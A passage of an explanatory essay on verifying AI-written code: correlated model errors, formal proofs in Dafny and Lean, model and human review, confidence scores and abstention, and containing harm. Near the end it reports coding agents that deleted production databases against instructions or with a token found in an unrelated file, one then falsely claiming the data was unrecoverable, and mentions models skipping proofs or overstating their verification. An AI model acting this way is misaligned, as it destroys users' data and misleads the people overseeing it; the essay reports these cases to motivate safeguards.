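independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on test questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the right answer. Neither study tested coding.

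Programs can fail in different ways for the same reason. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a problem on which 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of them came from one cause, a rule of thumb that ignored the structure of the input. Counting the patterns would have greatly overstated how diverse the programs were.

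Programs that people write separately don't fail independently either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed a preliminary set of 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs.

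At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. The preliminary tests were also unlikely to find such a fault. If a program fails on 419 inputs in a million, 200 random tests will miss the fault about 92% of the time.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible trio of the 48 programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a trio on 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore protects well against an occasional bad attempt, but much less against a mistake that many attempts share.

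The most common shared mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The agents had received 15 worked examples with the specification. One more example, with a flat triangle that fits inside the given circle even though the circle through its corners is too big, would have exposed the mistake in every version that made it.

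## Proving generated code correct

Only someone who had already thought of flat triangles would have added the example that exposes the circle mistake. Formal verification replaces such examples with a proof that covers every input.

Proving code correct requires a specification written in logic, the code, a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker. The checker is an ordinary program that goes through the proof line by line and rejects it if any line doesn't follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules.

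### Why an unreliable model can write the proof

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. If a model fails 99 times out of 100, the checker rejects the failed attempts and the only harm is wasted computing time.

Tests are much less reliable than proofs when a model is rarely right. Suppose only 1% of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula, only about 5% of the accepted programs are right. Every program that a sound proof checker accepts meets its specification, however rarely the model writes such programs. Retrying until the checker accepts a program is also safe, whereas each retry against tests gives a wrong program another chance to pass.

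All of this depends on the checker being correct, so its designers keep the part that has to be right, called the kernel, as small as they can. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof language, list several independently written kernels, and a cautious user can check the same proof with more than one.

### A contract for refunds

Here is a refund function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amounts are in cents and can't be negative, and `done` is the set of cancellation numbers the shop has already dealt with.

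```
method Refund(id: int, amount: nat)
  modifies this
  requires refunded <= paid
  ensures refunded <= paid
  ensures id in old(done) ==> refunded == old(refunded)
{
  if id !in done && refunded + amount <= paid {
    refunded := refunded + amount;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines give the conditions the function may assume, and the `ensures` lines give the conditions it must guarantee. The word `old` marks a value from before the call, and the arrow means "implies". The first guarantee is that the function never refunds more than the customer paid, and the second is that it never pays out on a cancellation already in `done`.

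The code keeps both promises, yet it refunds people twice. It never adds the cancellation's number to `done`, so the set stays empty. A customer who cancels one mug and presses the button three times gets $8.33 each time, or $24.99 altogether. Two stronger promises close the gap:

```
  ensures done == old(done) + {id}
  ensures if id !in old(done) && old(refunded) + amount <= paid
          then refunded == old(refunded) + amount
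          else refunded == old(refunded)
```

Dafny now rejects the function until it records the number. It also rejects a function that never refunds anyone.

The contract still leaves out who is cancelling and whether `amount` should be $16.67 or $25.00. It describes one call at a time, so two copies of the program on different servers could both find cancellation 7 missing from `done` and both pay. `refunded` is only a number in the shop's records, so if the payment service sends the money but the connection drops before its reply arrives, the records won't match the customer's bank account.

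The last promise is also almost as long as the code. Someone who misunderstands the refund rule would probably get both wrong in the same way.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and gave those that passed their quality checks to nine models. Each model had to write both the code and the proof. It usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

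| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. The model only has to add hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to find the steps of the proof itself. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it handles fixed-size machine integers, which can overflow. The researchers attribute the low Lean score mostly to training data, which contained far more Lean proofs about mathematics than about programs.

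A builder could achieve the rates in the last column because a proof checker identifies the correct attempt among several, whereas choosing by tests often yields a wrong one. The tasks were small, though, with most solutions under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often.

DafnyBench consists of 782 programs with the proof hints removed, and the model has to put them back. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, achieved by Claude Opus 4.1. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7% in *AxDafny* with a system that repeatedly repairs its proofs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training a model on the verifier's results raised its success on unseen DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. That training included a check for cheating that could override the verifier's result.

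Proofs used to be the hardest part of producing verified code. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote programs easily but struggled to prove them correct. Models have since improved so much at proofs that the specification is now often the weaker part.

### The largest programs so far

seL4, the core of an operating system, was a landmark of verification by hand. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took years of expert work, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recount. Both work for a company that sells verification.

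AI has greatly reduced the work of proving code correct. Category Labs, a blockchain company, proved by hand in July 2025 that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks, and *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says the company would not be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of that work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof in four days while a researcher watched.

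Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the biggest project. Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude work on 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests by feeding them random inputs. Claude proved that 239 of the test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

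The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

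The proofs don't show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs, because a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem. The 239 programs include only those Claude could prove, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of others that Claude could not. The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. Compiling the same library for another processor produces different instructions, which the proofs don't cover.

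*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most servers. Both projects verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate the result.

### Specifications that are weak, empty or wrong

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the verified solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. When a specification was too weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the verifier correctly accepted.

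Some mistakes in a specification do no harm. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, this version is false, so nobody can prove it and somebody will notice the mistake.

The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In the same way, if a typing mistake made the refund contract assume a payment below zero, the contract would guarantee nothing and Dafny would accept any code.

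Models often make mistakes when they write formal specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% meant the same as the original mathematics. In another study, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written Verus specifications.

Testing the specification on the owner's examples, with both right and wrong answers, will catch many of these faults, as it did for the refund conditions. At least one real order should also satisfy the specification's assumptions. If an older program does the same job, the builder can run it and the new program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it behaves as Python should. Its results matched the standard interpreter's on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the 850 or so differences were known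 edge cases.

Someone who knows the requirements still has to read the specification, which may be long. Xena gives the example of a recent AI proof in group theory whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The code may also prove a different theorem from the one a reader expects. Of the 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

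### Bugs around the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or produced wrong results.

When the paper came up on a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, warned that the bug count alone could mislead and quoted more of the findings. The researchers found bugs in the specifications, in the tools, and in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the outside world, but none in the verified protocols themselves, although they spent more than eight months looking. A specification can miss, for example, whether the system carries out a repeated request only once, according to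 lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*.

AI-written proofs have the same weak points. In early 2026 ten agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made anything smaller could satisfy that theorem, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, and it passed zlib's tests.

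*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had a Claude agent test lean-zip over a weekend without telling it that the code had proofs. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte archive could crash the program if its header listed several exabytes of data. The part of the program that reads archive headers had no proofs.

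The same kind of file exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. To reserve space for $n$ bytes, the runtime added 24 to $n$. If $n$ was the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program reserved only 23 bytes for an enormous amount of data. The clean result for the rest of lean-zip is encouraging, but Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs.

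Proof checkers can have bugs too. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of one from July 2026. Someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the team published a fix an hour after the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a bogus proof look checked. Such bugs are rare, but a model that searches for anything the checker will accept could find one. Checking the proof with a second kernel takes little effort and guards against bugs that the two don't share.

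A model can also skip the proof. Lean allows the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus have an `assume` statement that they accept without proof. Bursuc and colleagues rejected any solution that used either, and any other system needs the same check.

Some developers ask an AI model to rewrite an existing program in Lean and prove the rewritten version correct. This finds real bugs, and Tolmach and Klaus mention 16 sets of resulting fixes to one of Anthropic's products. But the proof covers only the rewritten version. If the model left out an error case when it rewrote the code, the proof would still succeed. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, nearly all the AI-written formal models of existing systems had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real code.

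### When a proof is worth attempting

A proof is most useful when the specification is much simpler than the code. For example, fast compression code is long and intricate, but its specification, that decompressing returns the original, fits on one line. A proof of the refund function adds less because its full specification is about as complicated as its code. A few lines of code and the owner's examples would serve the shop nearly as well as a proof, if a reviewer checks that the function records each cancellation.

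Proof also suits code that reads untrusted files, because attackers will look for inputs that the tests missed. The specification can be as simple as "never crashes", which works for almost any program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used projects of under 200,000 lines, and considers projects above a million lines unlikely to succeed.

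Code that agents will keep rewriting for speed is another good candidate for proof. Lorica (2026) argues in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* that proofs could make such work faster, because an agent can try bold changes and keep only those it can prove correct. A contract requiring a key-value store to return whatever the user put in would have ruled out the version that stored nothing. Each rewrite needs a new proof, but models can now write most of those.

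A proof isn't worth the effort while the requirements are still changing, or when nobody can state them precisely. It also can't cover a payment service that somebody else runs. For such parts the builder needs tests, reviewers and a careful release. The shop owner can't read a contract written in logic, so a proof helps her only if someone has checked the contract against what she wants. Her best chance of benefiting is probably through libraries that other people have already verified.

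## Reviewing code and deciding what to withhold

A reviewer can notice a missing rule that nobody wrote down as a test or a contract. For example, a good reviewer reading the code for the shop's refund page would ask why it never checks whose order it is showing. Software companies have long relied on colleagues to review code, and more and more of them now have a second model read each change first.

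### Review by a second model

The reviewing model usually gets the proposed change, its title and description, and a copy of the project that it can search and run. It returns a list of findings, most serious first, each describing something that could go wrong.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such a list includes a real bug, using 1,000 changes that had each introduced a known bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported later. The reviewing agents were not told that the changes contained bugs. Three other models voted on whether any of an agent's top five findings described the known bug.

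The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, found 47.7% overall. Much of the gain came from longer lists, since Opus 5 reported about six findings per change and Opus 4.6 just over two. Counting only the first finding on each list, Opus 4.6 found 36% of the bugs and Opus 5 found 42%. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the findings that matched none of these bugs were correct, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

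The detection rates are probably higher than they would be for bugs in general, because the collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. On 800 changes from two large company-owned projects, the agents' results fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those projects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they looked in the wrong place. Only about 8% of their steps involved running code. In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both described what the code was meant to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted the explanation. A builder could have the reviewer read the code once without the author's explanation, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

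*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found much lower detection rates with older models. The best of the nine systems tested found about a third of 174 known bugs. Most of the systems saw only the changed lines and could not explore the project. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the bugs, yet the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A sensible suggestion about style counts as useful, so a tool can score well on that measure while missing nearly every bug.

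Model reviewers also reject a lot of correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged whether short programs met their requirements. They often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt was elaborate than when it was simple.

Newer models have the same trouble with larger programs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time. If half of the code was correct, they rejected incorrect code only six percentage points more often than correct code. With the same gap, a reviewer that caught 70% of the incorrect code would also reject 64% of the correct code. Opus 5's high detection rates are compatible with this result, because an agent that lists six possible problems will often include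 the real one, but may well list problems in a flawless change too.

An accurate verdict does help agents correct their code. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier code. The agents completed 51% of the series on their own, and 59% when they were told if a request had failed hidden tests and had one chance to repair it. They fixed a tenth to a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when also told which test had failed. The repairs also raised, by three to nine percentage points, the share of series in which an agent broke something that had worked.

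Some teams use a model's verdict to decide which code changes a person sees. According to *AutoRefine* (2026), many of these teams never validate the reviewing model's prompt, and any validation goes out of date when the coding agent changes. A team can validate the reviewer by giving it some changes with known bugs and others that experts believe are sound, then counting its misses and false alarms.

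### Human reviewers

Fewer than half of the professionals in Fawzy and colleagues' survey said they always check all of the AI-generated code. A study reported in Cawley's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026) concluded that verification "has not kept pace".

Reviewers' attention falls as the amount of code grows. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which a smaller share of human reviewers' comments were useful on larger changes. Their model reviewers also did worse on larger changes, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a change's length cut the odds of finding the bug by about 40%.

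A good track record also makes people check less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If 95% of an agent's changes are right, a reviewer reads 19 correct changes for every faulty one, and each correct change makes careful reading seem less necessary.

The same researchers then had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, and on others it had either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that they did not catch. Participants readily found the defects that the checks exposed but often missed the silent ones, and they were often highly confident even when they missed one. Many had checked the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some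 saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

A reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review was thorough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program with AI, found almost no correlation between how many ways people checked the code and how confident they were in their checking (0.05). Their confidence was more strongly correlated with their trust in the tool (0.33) and their belief that they could do the task alone (0.30).

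People and models catch different bugs, so using both should help. In Yang and colleagues' collection, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and adding Opus 5's top five findings would raise that to 82.1%. That figure assumes that people act on every correct finding and keep looking as hard as before. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which model-written reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

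Yang and colleagues conclude that merging without human review is justified only for narrow, low-consequence changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that coding agents replace human inspection. The first conclusion fits the evidence better, since even the best agent missed 28% of the known bugs.

### Users who cannot read code

Suppose the shop owner gets a comment from a reviewing model that the page "does not verify that the logged-in customer owns the order". She can paste it into the coding agent, which will change something, but she can't tell whether the comment was a false alarm or whether the change fixed the problem, so she ends up relaying messages between two models.

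Even some programming knowledge may not be enough to review an agent's work. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes the same model doing the same task for a new developer and for a domain expert. The new developer accepted the agent's reports and moved on to the next requirement, while the expert repeatedly challenged its claims that it had verified the work. By turn 29, the new developer was withdrawing one of their own instructions as wrong. This is a single case, but the shop owner knows less than the new developer did.

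Review can still help her if the system acts on the findings itself or turns them into tests she can run. For example, it could tell her to "log in as a second customer and open order 1042", which she can do without knowing how to code. The system could run this test too, and should do so before showing her the page.

### Predicting which outputs are wrong

Reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful outputs if the system identified them, which requires a confidence score. Such scores have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right output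 has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

A system that is right 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which outputs to check. Another system that gave 99% to every right output and 98% to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly, but its confidence in the wrong outputs would be far too high.

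To measure calibration, researchers group outputs by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i \rvert$$

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs have a confidence of 95% and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 70% and half of them are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

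*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often its code is correct, for three models that are now obsolete. The error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, depending on the task and the type of score. When GPT-3.5 completed single lines of code with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% of the completions passed their tests. Rescaling the scores using outputs already known to be right or wrong cut the average error from 0.32 to 0.03. Some of that improvement didn't help separate correct code from incorrect code, because rescaling an uninformative score gives every output the average success rate as its score. A rescaling learned on line completion also made the scores much worse on whole functions.

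Token probabilities are a poor signal of whether code is correct because they measure how likely the text is, and incorrect code can also be likely text. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the average token probability was typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs. For two of the models, the incorrect programs had a higher average than the correct ones.

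Asking the model for its confidence works somewhat better, but not well. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks and state how likely each program was to be secure. The calibration error was 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o mini. About 34% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were insecure despite a stated confidence of 80% or more. Only about 14% of its outputs were secure, so at least seven in ten of its high-confidence outputs must have been insecure.

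The method probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers told the models to assume that the code worked, but counted any program that did not work as insecure. Excluding the programs that failed their functional tests reduced the calibration error by 31% to 39%, but it also discarded 46% to 86% of the programs. On tasks set in whole projects, the error averaged 0.70 to 0.73, partly because many patches did not build.

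*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model read the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
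| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Faulty tests in the benchmark explain some of the gap between estimated and measured success. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI later estimated, and GPT-5.2-Codex had been wrongly marked as failing all of them, its real success rate would be 65%, still below its estimate. Estimates made before the code was written were slightly better at separating successes from failures (0.53 to 0.64), though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer.

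Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration. In one task, a change added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that the change was correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would drop the field before the page displayed it, and estimated 25%. The change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for right and wrong changes about equally, which improves calibration but doesn't help anyone choose which changes to check.

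Several other signals do little better. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the development stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests. Agents in *The Little Scientist* (2026) predicted a range for their code's score before running it, and the score fell within that range 32% to 61% of the time. Most of the other scores fell below the range, and the predictions did not improve with experience. Discussion between models can make their stated confidence more misleading. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which is not specific to code, found that stated confidence rose by about 10 points in discussions that reached a wrong answer and by about 6 in those that reached a right one.

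Signals inside the model look more promising. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models as they worked. The classifiers predicted, with a discrimination of up to 0.83, whether the code was fully correct. The method requires access to the model's internals.

### Delivering only the more certain results

In selective delivery, the system delivers the outputs it is most confident in and withholds the rest, flags them or sends them to a person. Suppose 150 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system delivers the 600 with the highest confidence:

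| | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Held back | 400 | 126 | 31.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The error rate that users see falls from 15% to 4%, but someone has to deal with the 400 withheld outputs. If a reviewer reads them and catches 70% of the errors, 38 errors get past the reviewer. Together with the 24 in the outputs released without review, 62 errors reach users. If the reviewer had instead read 400 outputs chosen at random, those outputs would have contained only 60 errors, and 108 of the 150 errors would have reached users.

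The gain depends entirely on discrimination. If the score were uninformative, the 600 delivered outputs would contain about 90 errors, still a rate of 15%. The split in the table requires a discrimination of about 0.76, even if the score is uninformative about the order within each group. None of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked came close to 0.76, but the classifiers trained on internal activations did.

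Calibration matters when the builder wants a fixed confidence threshold for withholding outputs. The rule for setting one, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970, weighs the harm of a mistake against the harm of holding an output back. If letting an error through is 20 times as bad as having to check an output, the system should deliver an output unchecked only when its chance of being wrong is below one in 20. A system that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence will constantly break this rule.

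The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many errors remain after a model withholds answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model answered multiple-choice questions and withheld the 20% of its answers it was least sure of. Its error rate on the rest was 36.9% when the score was based on token probabilities and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers. The reduction in error was about half as large on another set of questions.

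Agreement between attempts is a natural score for deciding when to withhold code. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several programs and several tests, groups the programs that give the same outputs, and declines the task if no group is large enough. The system also drops tests on which the programs disagree widely, since these often contain invalid inputs. For example, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers may each handle a negative input differently.

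The system sets its thresholds on tasks with known answers, which gives a statistical guarantee that the average risk stays below a chosen limit, for example with 90% confidence. A declined task counts as zero risk, so the guarantee limits wrong programs delivered as a share of all requests. In the example above, that share is 2.4%, but 4% of the programs users receive are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Checking whether the attempts agree cannot detect a misreading that they all share.

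Withholding code also has drawbacks for users. Of the 400 outputs withheld in the example, 274 were correct, so more than two thirds of the refusals would be unnecessary. Users who get many of these refusals will look for a way around them, and the easiest is to ask again. Asking again gives a wrong output another chance to get through, just as retrying against tests does. The system should therefore record that it declined a request and keep the same decision until something changes, such as the user answering a question.

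Asking the user a question is usually more helpful than refusing. If six generated programs disagree on the refund for a partly shipped order, the system can ask the shop owner which amount is right and deliver everything else. Sending doubtful code to a human reviewer works only if someone qualified is available, and the shop owner would have to hire that person.

### Marking doubt in the code

A single confidence percentage for a whole program doesn't show which parts may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that removes the uncertain parts. It treats the program as a tree of nested pieces and cuts off branches until what remains can be completed into a correct program in a share of cases the builder chooses. Requiring a higher share leaves larger gaps. The programmer can see which parts the method kept and fill in the rest.

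The same idea can work in a running program, with the gap written as a stop:

```
def refund_for_cancelled_order(order):
    if not order.shipped_items:
        return order.amount_paid
    raise NeedsDecision("Some items have shipped. How much should we refund?")
```

A programmer reading this can see what is missing. The shop owner would never read it, so when the system delivers the page, it should also give her a list that turns these stops into plain questions. Otherwise she learns of the gap when the first customer cancels a partly shipped order.

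A specific doubt is also easier to act on than a general warning. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily found a defect once a check had visibly failed, so a reviewer that suspects a bug should try to find an input that makes the program give a wrong result. Users soon stop reading "This may contain errors" when it appears under every output, but even the shop owner can see that something is wrong when a refund of $25.00 appears next to an expected $16.67.

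## Limiting the harm of errors that get through

If the refund page pays back $25.00 instead of $16.67, the shop loses $8.33. If nobody notices for a month, the shop loses that amount on every such order, and if the faulty code also deletes order records, the owner can't tell whom she overpaid. The harm from an error depends on what the faulty code can reach, how many people use it, how soon somebody notices and whether anyone can undo the damage. A builder can reduce the harm in all four ways without knowing what the error will be.

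### Separate environments and limited permissions

Programmers usually keep a test environment, where mistakes are harmless, separate from the production environment that customers use. In July 2025 an app on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, used the same database for both. SaaStr, which runs a community for software businesses, was building the app and published an account of what happened.

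After nine days of work, an AI coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data, including 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. It ran the commands after some of its database queries came back empty. It also reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it.

Replit then added the missing separation by giving each app its own production database and keeping the agent out of it by default. It also improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze.

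Keeping an agent's work separate from production contains the mistakes it makes along the way, but the finished code still goes to production. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app also applies changes in the test database's structure to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deletes the gift card column while tidying the test database, the real gift card data can disappear when the owner presses "publish".

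PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a separate test environment but still lost its production database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the loss to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, as does Abdelwahab, an employee of its hosting company Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

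The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A single request deleted the volume that held the production database and its backups. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once.

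The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he helped the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Three measures were missing: a token limited to its job, a delay before deletion, and a backup that the same request could not reach. Railway kept off-site copies, but Crane had no access to them. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

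Written rules failed in both cases. PocketOS's project file forbade destructive actions, and when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterwards like any other reply. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on it. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the tokens and services have to enforce the limits.

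The agent writing the refund page's code doesn't need the key to the payment service. The live page needs a key that can issue refunds, preferably only up to $200 without the owner's approval. Such limits can't prevent errors in what the page is allowed to do. A page that may refund $25.00 can still do so wrongly, and a page that has to read orders can still show them to the wrong customer.

### Releasing to a few users first

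A flag is a switch that turns new code on for chosen users. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, recommends releasing a change behind a flag where practical, starting with a small group and watching its error rate.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and the new code fails on one request in 1,000. Releasing the code to 1% of users instead of everyone reduces the expected number of failures from about 100 a day to about one. With the smaller release, the chance of at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days.

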